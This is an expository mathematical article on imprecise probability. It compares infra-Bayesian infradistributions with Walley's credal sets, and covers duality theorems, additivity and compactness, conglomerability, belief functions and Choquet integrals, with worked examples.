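Every coherent L is concave, because superadditivity gives L(λf + (1 − λ)g) ≥ L(λf) + L((1 − λ)g), and positive homogeneity then takes λ and 1 − λ outside. Conversely, concavity and positive homogeneity imply superadditivity, because L(f + g) = 2L((f + g)/2) ≥ L(f) + L(g). An infradistribution h must be concave but need not be positively homogeneous. Since h(0) = 0, concavity still implies that h(λf) ≥ λh(f) when λ is between 0 and 1, so scaling up a gamble can lower its value per unit but can't raise it.

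Infradistributions can also break the rule that adding a constant to a gamble raises its value by that constant. In the example, adding 0.5 to (0.5, 0) gives (1, 0.5), whose value is min(1, 0.75) = 0.75. The value rises by only 0.25 because the a-measure that now gives the minimum has mass 1/2.

### Legendre–Fenchel duality

Kosoy and Appel call their version of the envelope theorem LF-duality, after Adrien-Marie Legendre and Werner Fenchel. It relies on the fact that a well-behaved concave function is the minimum of all the affine functions (linear plus a constant) above it, just as a concave curve is the lower edge of its tangent lines. Each affine function of f has the form m(f) + b, where the measure m corresponds to a tangent's slope and the offset b to its height at f = 0.

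To convert h to a set, take each m and find the smallest offset that lifts m(f) to at least h(f) for every f:

b*(m) = sup over f of [ h(f) − m(f) ].

The function b* is a convex conjugate. It appears in the infra-Bayesian posts as (h′)*(m), where h′(f) = −h(−f). With this change of sign, the standard definition for convex functions applies. The set H consists of all pairs (m, b) with b ≥ b*(m).

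In the example, the weights (1/2, 1/4) need an offset of 1/4, because together they form the average of the two original a-measures. For the weights (1/2, 1/2), no offset is large enough. The gamble (1 − n, 1 − 2n) has h(f) = 1 − n and m(f) = 1 − 1.5n, so the offset would have to be at least n/2 for every n.

The envelope theorem is the special case in which h(cf) = c·h(f) for every c ≥ 0. If h(f) − m(f) is positive for some f, then multiplying f by a large enough number makes the difference as large as we like. The smallest offset is therefore either 0 or infinite. It is 0 when m(f) ≥ h(f) for every f, that is, when m belongs to M(L).

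Stating the duality precisely requires two more definitions, upper completion and minimal points. Many sets of a-measures have the same h, because adding an a-measure that is never the worst one doesn't change h. Upper completion adds all of these redundant elements, so that each h has one standard set. A minimal point is an element that upper completion could not have added. Minimal points alone determine h. Aryal and colleagues' software stores an infradistribution as only the minimal points that aren't mixtures of others, much as a polygon can be stored as its corners.

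The duality is the subject of Theorems 4 and 5 in the post that follows Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction. That version restricts gambles to continuous functions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Theorem 4 goes from a set H to its functional h, meaning a function that takes gambles as inputs, and derives the properties on the right of this table from those on the left:

| Set H | Functional h |
|---|---|
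| Nonempty, closed and convex | Concave |
| Upper complete | −∞ for any f with payoffs outside [0, 1] |
| Minimal points have no negative weights | Monotone: if f ≥ g everywhere, h(f) ≥ h(g) |
| Masses of minimal points have an upper bound | Lipschitz: a small change in f changes h by at most a fixed multiple |
| Smallest offset is 0 and smallest λ + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |

Theorem 5 starts from a functional h with the properties on the right of the table and uses the convex conjugate to construct H. This construction and the one from H to h are inverses. Both theorems also have a version with a weaker bound on the minimal points, in which h is uniformly continuous but need not be Lipschitz. A minimum of affine functions is concave whether or not the set is convex, so convexity and concavity match less closely than the table suggests. The convexity and closedness conditions serve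 to make the set unique, as they do for credal sets, and the proof again uses separating hyperplanes.

The last row is normalisation, which replaces the rule that probabilities add up to 1. If h fails it, we can normalise h by subtracting h(0) from every offset and then dividing all weights and offsets by h(1) − h(0). For example, if h has weights (0.5, 0) with offset 0.1 and weights (0, 0.25) with offset 0.25, then h(0) = 0.1 and h(1) = 0.5, so normalising gives (1.25, 0) with offset 0 and (0, 0.625) with offset 0.375. This doesn't work when h(0) = h(1), because it would mean dividing by zero. The worst-case value is then the same for every gamble.

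Duality also translates operations on sets into operations on functionals. The union of two sets corresponds to the pointwise minimum of their functionals, and a weighted mixture of the sets corresponds to the weighted average of the functionals. Aryal and colleagues use unions to represent Knightian uncertainty and mixtures to represent ordinary probabilities. The bettor's credal set is such a mixture, with weight 0.8 on the distribution (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) and 0.2 on the vacuous set.

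### What the signed measures were for

The 2020 posts introduce sa-measures before infradistributions. These "signed a-measures", which allow negative weights, arise because payoffs are restricted to the interval from 0 to 1.

Suppose that H contains the a-measure with value f(0). If payoffs are at most 1, an a-measure with value 1 for every gamble is always worth at least as much, so upper completion should add it. But the difference between the two is 1 − f(0), which has a weight of −1 on outcome 0, so adding an ordinary a-measure to the first can't produce the second. Kosoy and Appel therefore defined an sa-measure as a signed measure with an offset at least as large as the total size of its negative weights. These are the pairs whose value is never negative for payoffs between 0 and 1, and upper completion consists of adding them to the elements of H. They compare sa-measures to negative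 probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

Later posts allow all bounded payoffs, which removes the problem. If f(0) = 3, then 1 − f(0) = −2, so the constant a-measure is no longer redundant. More generally, if a pair has any nonzero weight, some large enough positive or negative payoff makes its value negative, so the only additions that can never lower h are increases in the offset. Upper completion therefore only raises offsets, and a point is minimal when its offset cannot go lower.

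The conjugate can't produce negative weights either. If m had a negative weight on some outcome, a gamble f with a large enough payoff there and 0 elsewhere would make m(f) + b negative, while a monotone h with h(0) = 0 would still give f a value of at least 0.

With the wider range of payoffs, an infradistribution must give values to gambles that an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 will never face, and fixing h at the constants 0 and 1 becomes more arbitrary. Kosoy and Appel accepted these drawbacks mainly because several operations, including the intersection of two sets, behave better. They also allowed more general outcome spaces, which required an extra compactness condition that the next section explains.

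### Testing for crispness

An infradistribution is crisp if it is just a credal set. In terms of the functional, the test is whether

h(c + af) = c + ah(f) for every gamble f, every constant c and every a ≥ 0.

Every minimal point of the set must have λ = 1 and b = 0. The condition applies only to minimal points because upper completion adds points with b > 0 to every infradistribution, including crisp ones.

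Four infradistributions on {0, 1} show the ways of passing and failing. Each has the form h(f) = min(f(0), λf(1) + b), and they differ only in λ and b:

| λ | b | h(f) | Kosoy and Appel's name | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | min(f(0), f(1)) | crisp | scaling and adding constants |
| 1 | 0.2 | min(f(0), f(1) + 0.2) | C-additive | adding constants only |
| 2 | 0 | min(f(0), 2f(1)) | homogeneous | scaling only |
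| 1/2 | 1/2 | min(f(0), f(1)/2 + 1/2) | cohomogeneous | scaling of differences from the constant 1 |

An infradistribution is C-additive exactly when all its minimal points have λ = 1, homogeneous when they all have b = 0, and cohomogeneous when they all have λ + b = 1. Any two of these conditions imply the third and make the infradistribution crisp.

The envelope theorem is the only duality result a reader needs for crisp infradistributions. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend over their own introduction, uses only credal sets for simplicity. The more general theory is needed when an update produces offsets or masses other than 1.

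### Convex lower previsions and risk measures

Statisticians and financial mathematicians had given up scaling well before 2020. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, study lower expectations that are monotone and concave and that rise by c when a gamble rises by c. They prove an envelope theorem for these convex lower previsions:

L(f) = min over p in some set of [ E_p(f) + α(p) ],

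where α assigns a number to each distribution. If α is 0 everywhere, L is coherent. If its smallest value is 0, L has the centered convexity of the last section. The numbers α(p) are then offsets under another name, and on a finite Ω the centered convex lower previsions are the C-additive infradistributions.

Without centering, α can be negative. Pelessoni and Vicig give the example of a cautious person who asks several experts to value some gambles, subtracts a larger penalty from the figures of experts they trust less, and uses the lowest result for each gamble. If every penalty is positive, this person puts a negative value on a gamble that pays nothing. That is peculiar but avoids sure loss, whereas a positive price for the same gamble would mean paying for nothing. For conditional prices, Pelessoni and Vicig show that, under suitable conditions, a minimum of shifted conditional expectations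 is convex, but they don't show that every convex conditional prevision has this form.

In finance, −L(f) is a risk measure, the amount of money that someone must add to a position f to make it acceptable. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied were among those who introduced convex risk measures in 2002, partly to deal with liquidity. An investor who has to sell a large holding quickly may get a worse price per share than one who sells a small holding. In the C-additive example above, doubling a position can likewise more than double the reserve it needs. A position that gains 1 on outcome 0 and loses 1 on outcome 1 has the value min(1, −0.8) = −0.8, so it needs 0.8 in reserve. Doubling the position gives min(2, −1.8) = −1.8, so it needs 1.8.

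Offsets were therefore not a new mathematical idea in 2020, although Kosoy and Appel's use of them in updating was new. Allowing masses other than 1 does go beyond convex lower previsions, because it breaks the rule that adding a constant to a gamble adds the same constant to its lower prevision. Readers who know convex risk measures will recognise most of the duality theorem, but they can no longer assume that h(f + c) = h(f) + c.

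## Choosing the outcome space and the kind of additivity

Walley's credal sets and crisp infradistributions describe the same beliefs when Ω is finite, but they can differ when Ω is infinite. This is because Walley allowed every bounded function on Ω as a gamble, while Kosoy and Appel allow only continuous ones. Their restriction affects which probabilities a credal set can contain and which events an agent can condition on.

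### Finite and countable additivity

A probability P is finitely additive if P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B can't both happen. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of events. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, … can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …. Most textbooks assume countable additivity, which rules out a fair lottery over the natural numbers because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to 0. A finitely additive probability can give every number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1.

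De Finetti's betting argument supports only finite additivity, because the opponent combines finitely many bets. Pelessoni and Vicig note that if a collection of events is closed under "and", "or" and "not", the probabilities on it that pass de Finetti's test are exactly the finitely additive ones. The members of Walley's credal sets therefore need only be finitely additive.

### A credal set with no countably additive members

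For a gamble f on the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, …, let

h(f) = liminf f(n) = lim as N → ∞ of inf over n ≥ N of f(n).

These prices don't depend on what f pays on any finite set of numbers. Someone with these prices would pay nothing for a bet on the even numbers, because it loses infinitely often, but would not sell it for less than 1, because it also wins infinitely often.

De Bock (2018), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, shows that the three axioms for coherence still suffice when there are infinitely many outcomes, and h satisfies them:

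1. The infimum of f over n ≥ N is at least its infimum over all n, so h(f) ≥ inf f.
2. Multiplying f by λ > 0 multiplies each of these infima, and so their limit, by λ.
3. The infimum of f + g over n ≥ N is at least the sum of the separate infima, and the inequality remains true in the limit.

Let p be any member of the credal set of h. The gamble that pays −1 on the number k and 0 elsewhere has h-value 0, so its expected value under p, −p(k), is at least 0. Hence p(k) = 0 for every k. If p were countably additive, the probability of the whole set would be 0 + 0 + … = 0, but it must be 1. So the credal set has no countably additive members.

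It isn't empty, though. It consists of all the finitely additive probabilities that give every number probability 0. Under any of these, for every N, the numbers below N contribute nothing to the expected value of f, so the expected value is at least the infimum of f over n ≥ N. Some members are nonprincipal ultrafilters, which give every set of numbers a probability of either 0 or 1, with 0 for every finite set. Proofs that nonprincipal ultrafilters exist use the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down explicitly.

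### Adding a point at infinity

Add one more outcome, ∞, and let the distance between m and n be |1/m − 1/n|, with 1/∞ = 0. The numbers now approach ∞ just as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … approach 0. The enlarged space is compact, which for a metric space means that every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point of the space. A gamble is continuous on it exactly when f(n) converges to f(∞). For such gambles the liminf is simply the limit, so

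h(f) = f(∞).

This is the expected value of f under the point mass at ∞, the distribution that gives ∞ probability 1. The point mass is the only countably additive distribution that gives continuous gambles these values.

We have lost some gambles. A bet on the even numbers alternates between 0 and 1, so no payoff at ∞ can make it continuous. Members of the original credal set assigned different probabilities to the even numbers, and the remaining gambles can't capture that difference. To keep the bet, we could add two points instead of ∞, one approached by the even numbers and the other by the odd numbers. Then h(f) would be the smaller of f's payoffs at the two new points, and the credal set would be the segment between two point masses. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) uses the same method more generally, enlarging a space of outcomes to a compact one on which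 merely coherent degrees of belief satisfy the countable version of coherence.

The countable additivity comes from the Riesz representation theorem. Suppose E gives a value to every continuous gamble on a compact metric space, is linear, is never negative for a gamble that never loses, and satisfies E(1) = 1. Then E is the expected value under exactly one countably additive probability on the Borel sets, which are the events built from open sets by complements and countable unions.

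Countable additivity need not be assumed here, because it follows from compactness. If gambles f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … decrease to 0 at every outcome, countable additivity requires their expected values to go to 0 too. When the gambles are continuous and the space is compact, their maximum payoffs go to 0 by Dini's theorem, and so do their expected values, which can't exceed those maximums. On the natural numbers alone, the bets on "n is at least N" decrease to 0 at every outcome as N grows, but h gives each of them the value 1. Once ∞ is an outcome, the continuous versions of these bets all pay 1 at ∞, so they no longer decrease to 0 at every outcome.

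The two approaches can disagree about a discontinuous gamble when they start from the same prices for continuous ones. With the prices h(f) = f(∞), natural extension gives a bet on ∞ a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, because a finitely additive probability that matches these prices can give every number probability 0 and ∞ any probability. The measure from the Riesz theorem gives ∞ probability 1.

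### What compactness provides

Whether a credal set is closed depends on how convergence of probabilities is defined. In the weak topology, pₙ converges to p if the expected value of every bounded continuous gamble under pₙ converges to its expected value under p. Point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on therefore converge to the point mass at 1. They do not converge to it in total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of all events, because each assigns probability 0 to the outcome 1, while the point mass at 1 assigns it probability 1. Kosoy and Appel prefer the weak topology partly because it suits learning. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions for a very long time and then differ are close in the weak topology, but can be far apart in total variation.

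On a compact metric space, the countably additive probabilities form a compact set in the weak topology. Credal sets are closed subsets of this set, so they are compact too. For this reason, *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers only countably additive probabilities, while acknowledging that Walley's framework is broader. It also shows that a credal set can be recovered from its upper expectations for a suitable countable list of continuous gambles.

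Since E_p(f) varies continuously with p, it has a minimum on a compact credal set, so some member is the worst case for f. Walley's theory also has this property. Finitely additive probabilities form a compact set if convergence means convergence for every bounded gamble, and *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) relies on compactness of this kind. But when Ω is infinite, no metric describes that topology. The point masses at 1, 2, 3, … have no convergent subsequence, because for any subsequence we can choose a gamble that alternates between 0 and 1 along it. Proofs then need a more general notion of limit, whereas ordinary sequences are enough in the infra-Bayesian setting.

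Compactness also guarantees that an agent has an optimal policy. Suppose an outcome is an infinite history of actions and observations, with finitely many of each possible at every step. The distance between two histories is γᵗ, where t is the first step at which they differ and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Histories form a compact space, and so do policies, which specify an action after every finite history. If two policies agree for the first T steps, they produce the same probabilities for those steps in any environment, so when T is large they give a continuous gamble nearly the same expected value. The bound on the difference is the same for all environments, so the lower expectation over a set of environments also varies continuously with the policy. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum, and a policy that attains it is optimal.

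Continuity matters here as much as compactness. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 for never pressing it. Waiting longer is always better as long as the agent eventually presses the button, so no policy is best. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses it. Discounted sums of bounded rewards avoid this problem because they are continuous.

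### Spaces that are not compact

Kosoy and Appel later extended the theory to Polish spaces. These have a metric under which every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space. They also have a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space. The real line and the natural numbers, with their usual distances, are examples.

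Every function on the natural numbers without ∞ is continuous, so restricting gambles to bounded continuous functions excludes no bounded gamble, and the liminf example is allowed again. To rule it out, Kosoy and Appel require compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there must be a compact set C such that if two gambles agree on C, their values differ by at most ε times the largest difference between their payoffs. A single countably additive probability on a Polish space always meets this condition, because for every ε some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε. A credal set needs, for each ε, one compact set that works for all its members.

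Compact sets of natural numbers are finite, and changing a gamble on a finite set doesn't change its value under h, so h fails the test. Complete ignorance, whose lower expectation is inf f, fails too. It gives the constant gamble 1 the value 1, but if we change the payoff to 0 outside a finite set C, the value drops to 0 however large C is. An infradistribution therefore can't represent complete ignorance about a natural number, although Walley's theory can. Adding ∞ as a possible outcome makes the space compact, so the vacuous credal set is allowed.

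### Which events an agent can condition on

The infra-Bayesian update rule, which a later section covers, evaluates gambles that equal f when an event A happens and another function g when it doesn't. Even if f and g are continuous, the combined gamble may jump at the boundary of A. It is sure to be continuous only if the indicator 1_A is continuous, which means that A is clopen (both A and its complement are open).

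On the interval from 0 to 1, the only clopen events are the impossible event and the certain event. So an agent whose outcomes are temperatures on a continuous scale can't condition directly on "above 20 degrees". It can instead update on a continuous likelihood function, such as one that rises from 0 at 19.9 degrees to 1 at 20.1. Since real thermometers are imprecise, such a function may describe the evidence better.

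The event that a history begins with a particular sequence of T actions and observations is clopen. Any history close enough to a given one shares its first T steps, so either both belong to the event or neither does. The event that a particular observation never occurs is not clopen, but no agent could confirm it in finite time. If a single observation can be any real number, however, even an event about the first T steps may not be clopen, because histories that are arbitrarily close can differ in those steps.

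When extending the theory to Polish spaces, Kosoy and Appel considered allowing bounded measurable functions. These include the indicator of every Borel set, so an agent could condition on any such event. But by duality, the functionals on these functions would correspond to sets of finitely additive measures. Kosoy and Appel expected subtle problems throughout their proofs, which rely on textbook results about countably additive measures, and they didn't want to deal with objects like ultrafilters. They thought the change could probably be made if someone needed discontinuous functions. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a similar choice in game theory in a footnote. It calls finite additivity more satisfying philosophically, but reports insurmountable difficulties in an existence proof without countable additivity.

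Discontinuous events can also lack a worst case. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) points out that a compact credal set need not attain its lower probability for a closed event. For example, let pₙ give probability 1/n to the outcome 0 and the rest to the outcome 1/n. These distributions converge weakly to the point mass at 0. The smallest credal set containing them gives the event {0} a lower probability of 0, even though every member gives it a positive probability.

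Edalat and colleagues represent an event by two disjoint open sets, one where it definitely happens and one where it definitely doesn't, leaving the remaining outcomes undecided. Conditional probabilities then become intervals. In one of their examples, a quantity x is uniform between 0 and 1. A sensor definitely reads "high" when x is between 0.6 and 1 and definitely doesn't when x is between 0.1 and 0.6, while its behaviour below 0.1 is unknown. x is definitely critical between 0.8 and 0.85, and definitely not critical below 0.7 or above 0.95. Given a high reading, the formula bounds the probability that x is critical between 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The upper bound is valid but looser than necessary. The probability is highest when the sensor reads "high" only above 0.6 and everything from 0.7 to 0.95 is critical, which gives 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

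Aryal and colleagues cite this work as similar to theirs because both use finite representations, but their software handles only finite outcome sets, where every event is clopen.

### Conglomerability

Finite additivity can also create a conflict between a person's beliefs before and after an observation. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and then picks a natural number. After heads, they pick n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After tails, they use a finitely additive fair lottery, so every number has probability 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads given any number n is

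(½ · 2⁻ⁿ) / (½ · 2⁻ⁿ + ½ · 0) = 1.

A person with these beliefs would sell a bet on heads for 0.6 before learning the number and buy the bet back for 0.9 afterwards, whatever the number was, so they would lose 0.3 for certain.

Conglomerability excludes such cases by requiring that a gamble be acceptable unconditionally if it is acceptable conditional on every event in a partition. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the general result that a failure of conglomerability exposes a person to a sure loss from countably many bets. Countably additive probabilities are always conglomerable for countable partitions.

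Walley thought rational beliefs should be conglomerable for every partition, and added this to the axioms for acceptable gambles. Peter Williams, whose 1975 theory influenced Walley's, had not required it, and *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) notes that de Finetti rejected it. One argument for the requirement is Walley's theorem, cited in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023), that a lower expectation has conditional versions coherent with it exactly when it is conglomerable. An argument against it is that some useful constructions may no longer exist. De Bock shows that separate beliefs about two unrelated quantities always have a most cautious joint model under Williams's definition, but may have none under Walley's. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) takes a middle position and requires conglomerability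 only for partitions that someone intends to condition on. That seems the most reasonable choice, since the sure loss in the coin example depends on learning the number.

Infra-Bayesians who work on compact spaces can avoid the dispute. Any partition of a compact space into open sets is finite, so the events that an agent can condition on directly never form an infinite partition. For finite partitions, conglomerability follows from the ordinary rule that the sum of two acceptable gambles is acceptable.

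## Describing a credal set by few numbers: capacities, belief functions and Choquet integrals

A credal set can have any number of corners, so a list of them may be long. Lower probabilities are often a shorter description. With three outcomes, only six events are neither impossible nor certain, so the full list has six numbers. For some credal sets, the lower probabilities determine the whole set and a quick sorting calculation can replace the linear program, but for others they leave out information that affects decisions.

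### Capacities and their cores

A capacity ν gives each event a number, with 0 for the impossible event, 1 for the certain event, and ν(A) ≤ ν(B) whenever A is contained in B. Ordinary probabilities are capacities, but a capacity need not be additive. Its core is the credal set that the numbers describe:

core(ν) = { p : p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A }.

As before, the lower bounds on all events also determine the upper ones.

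The core may be empty. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives the example of two outcomes with ν = 0.6 each. No distribution can give both outcomes a probability of at least 0.6, and someone who buys a bet on each at these prices is sure to lose money. A capacity is a coherent lower probability if, for every event A, some member of the core gives A exactly the probability ν(A).

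A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events A and B,

ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

Rearranging gives ν(A or B) − ν(A) ≥ ν(B) − ν(A and B). Each side is the change in ν from adding the outcomes that are in B but not in A, so adding them to A must raise ν at least as much as adding them to the smaller event "A and B". Every 2-monotone capacity is coherent. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, observe that 2-monotonicity has no natural meaning in terms of betting or frequencies. People use it because it makes calculations easier.

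### Belief functions and possibility measures

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a more special kind of capacity. It starts from a mass assignment m, which distributes a total mass of 1 among nonempty events. The mass m(B) supports B as a whole and doesn't favour any outcome within it. Adding up masses gives a belief function, Bel, and a plausibility function, Pl:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over the events B contained in A,

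Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over the events B that overlap A.

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains the masses using the example of a coded message. Someone picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and the message means "the truth is in B" for a set B that depends on the code. Then m(B) is the probability that the message means B, Bel(A) is the probability that it implies A, and Pl(A) is the probability that it doesn't contradict A.

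Ellsberg's urn has mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Black has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3, which are the lower and upper probabilities found earlier. To get a distribution in the core, divide each mass among the outcomes of its event in any way. Every member of the core arises like this, so the worst case puts each mass on the outcome that pays least:

L(f) = Σ m(A) · (smallest payoff of f on A).

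The upper expectation uses the largest payoffs instead. For a gamble that pays 6 on red, 9 on black and 3 on yellow,

L(f) = 1/3 · 6 + 2/3 · 3 = 4 and U(f) = 1/3 · 6 + 2/3 · 9 = 8.

Philippe Smets proposed dividing each mass equally when it is time to bet. In the urn, this gives every colour a probability of 1/3, which makes red and black equally attractive. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) points out that the proposal therefore doesn't explain the choices Ellsberg described.

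The bettor whose lower probabilities for a, b and c were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 also has a belief function. Those numbers are the masses of the three outcomes, and the remaining 0.2 is the mass of the whole set {a, b, c}. With these masses, the formula for L(f) above gives the same result as the one derived from the bettor's triangle. Combining one distribution with complete ignorance in this way is called ε-contamination, and a later section uses it for learning.

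To recover the masses from a capacity, start with the smallest events. A single outcome has mass ν, and each larger event has whatever part of its ν the events inside it haven't already supplied. As a formula, this is the Möbius inverse:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) ν(B), with the sum running over all B contained in A,

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. The capacity is a belief function exactly when no mass is negative. In one of Miranda's examples, each of three outcomes has a lower probability of 0.2 and each pair has 0.6. The single outcomes therefore have mass 0.2 each, and so do the pairs, since 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. That already adds up to 1.2, so the whole set must have mass −0.2. This capacity is 2-monotone but not a belief function. Many texts define belief functions by an inequality instead, which extends 2-monotonicity from two events to any number of them.

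If the events with positive mass are nested, the plausibility function is a possibility measure. Suppose a witness's description of a stranger puts mass 0.6 on ages 30 to 40 and 0.4 on ages 20 to 50. Every age from 30 to 40 then has possibility 1, and the other ages from 20 to 50 have possibility 0.4. The possibility of any event is the largest possibility of an age in it, so one number per outcome is enough to specify the measure. The corresponding belief function is called a necessity measure.

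Each kind of capacity in this table includes all the kinds below it:

| Kind of capacity | Requirement | Example outside the next kind |
|---|---|---|
| any capacity | larger events never have smaller numbers | 0.6 for each of two outcomes |
| coherent lower probability | the core attains every ν(A) | two coin tosses with an unknown link, described below |
| 2-monotone | the inequality for A and B | 0.2 for each of three outcomes, 0.6 for each pair |
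| belief function | no negative masses | masses 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, with 0.2 on the whole set |
| necessity measure | nested events | |

An ordinary probability distribution is a belief function with all its mass on single outcomes. It is a necessity measure only if one outcome is certain.

Shafer did not regard Bel(A) as a lower bound on a true probability. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote his warning that the theory's rule for combining evidence can give misleading results if the numbers are treated as bounds. Older infra-Bayesian posts use "belief function" differently, to mean the map from policies to beliefs that is now called a causal law.

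### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral extends a capacity from events to gambles. For a bounded gamble f,

C(f) = min f + ∫ ν(f ≥ t) dt, with t running from min f to max f,

where ν(f ≥ t) is the capacity of the event that f pays at least t. If ν is a probability distribution, this is the expected value. With finitely many outcomes, it takes three steps:

1. Sort the outcomes from highest payoff to lowest.
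2. Add them to an event one at a time in that order, and record how much ν rises at each step.
3. Use these increases as weights for the payoffs, and add up.

In the urn, the order is black (9), red (6), yellow (3). The lower probability is 0 for black, 1/3 for "black or red" and 1 for all three colours, so the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3:

C(f) = 9 · 0 + 6 · 1/3 + 3 · 2/3 = 4.

The upper probabilities of the same events are 2/3, 1 and 1. They give weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a value of 8.

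Both answers agree with the calculation from the masses. More generally, if ν is 2-monotone, the Choquet integral of every gamble equals the gamble's lower expectation over the core. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda, 2008) credits Walley with this theorem and extends it to capacities defined on only some events.

To see why, number the outcomes in sorted order and let Aᵢ contain the first i of them. Any distribution p gives f the expected value

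E_p(f) = f(ωₙ) + Σ [f(ωᵢ) − f(ωᵢ₊₁)] p(Aᵢ), with i running from 1 to n − 1.

Replacing p with ν gives the Choquet integral. The differences in brackets are nonnegative, and p(Aᵢ) ≥ ν(Aᵢ) for every p in the core, so the Choquet integral never exceeds the lower expectation. The two are equal if a single p in the core satisfies p(Aᵢ) = ν(Aᵢ) for all i. Augustin and Schollmeyer cite a lemma that such a distribution exists for every increasing chain of events exactly when ν is 2-monotone. The probabilities of this distribution are the weights from the sorting procedure, which in the urn example describe the composition with no black balls.

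Each order of the outcomes yields one corner of the core in this way, and there are no other corners. The core of a 2-monotone capacity on n outcomes therefore has at most n! corners, as *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) also proves. This bound is six for three outcomes and more than three million for ten, so for a large problem, sorting the outcomes takes much less computation than listing the corners.

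### When sorting gives the wrong answer

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, shows how the method can fail. A coin is tossed twice. Heads has probability 1/2 each time, but the tosses may be linked in any way. For example, someone might place the coin the second time so that it always matches the first toss, or always differs from it. These two mechanisms are the corners of the credal set:

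| Mechanism | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always match | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| always differ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The expected number of heads is 1 under both, so its lower and upper expectations are both 1. But the lower probability of two heads is 0, and the lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, so the Choquet integral is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. With upper probabilities, the integral is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

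The credal set here is the whole core, so the event bounds lose no information about it. Two heads are least likely if the tosses always differ, while at least one head is least likely if they always match. No single distribution attains both lower probabilities, so the capacity can't be 2-monotone. The inequality fails when A is heads on the first toss and B is heads on the second, because 1/2 + 0 is less than 1/2 + 1/2.

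Sources disagree about how often coherent lower probabilities are 2-monotone. Walley wrote that most of those he had met in applications were not, while Miranda says in a lecture that almost all models in the literature are. They may be counting different things. Coherent bounds on the probabilities of single outcomes always give a 2-monotone capacity, and so do bounds on a cumulative distribution function. Researchers often choose such models for convenience. Comparisons between events don't always give a 2-monotone capacity, and Walley reports that 2-monotonicity becomes less likely as the number of outcomes grows. With three outcomes, every coherent lower probability is 2-monotone, so small textbook examples can make the condition look safer to assume than it is.

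### What event bounds leave out

Sometimes the bounds themselves are inadequate. Suppose that a person judges only that a is at least as probable as b, with c as the third possible outcome. The credal set is

K = { p : p(a) ≥ p(b) }.

K is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), where the coordinates are the probabilities of a, b and c. Over K, the probability of a ranges from 0 to 1, b from 0 to 1/2, and c from 0 to 1. Each pair of outcomes is the complement of a single outcome, so these ranges determine the range for every event. The only informative bound is that b has probability at most 1/2.

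The distribution (0, 1/2, 1/2) meets all these bounds but makes b more probable than a, so it belongs to the core but not to K. The gamble that pays 1 on a, −1 on b and 0 on c has a lower expectation of 0 over K, which restates the original judgement, but −1/2 over the core. Someone who stored only the event bounds would not accept this gamble even with a bonus of 0.4, although the original judgement makes the gamble with the bonus worth at least 0.4.

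The Choquet integral differs from the lower expectation over K even though the capacity is 2-monotone. The capacity is in fact a necessity measure, with mass 1/2 on {a, c} and 1/2 on the whole set. The integral gives the lower expectation over the core, −1/2, but K is smaller than the core. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) states that the two are equal for any credal set with a 2-monotone lower probability, but K is a counterexample. The credal set must also have the same lower expectations as the core. This matters in machine learning, where people often build credal sets from the predictions of several models. *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) notes that the mixtures of finitely many distributions usually form only part of the core of their lower probability.

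No other capacity could represent K through a Choquet integral. As *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) recounts, David Schmeidler proved in 1986 that a functional on gambles is a Choquet integral exactly when it is monotone, assigns 1 to the constant gamble 1, and is additive for comonotonic gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if they never rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders. A bet on a and a bet on "a or c" are comonotonic, and their lower expectations over K are 0 and 1/2. Their sum pays 2 on a, 0 on b and 1 on c, and its lower expectation is 1 rather than the 1/2 that additivity requires.

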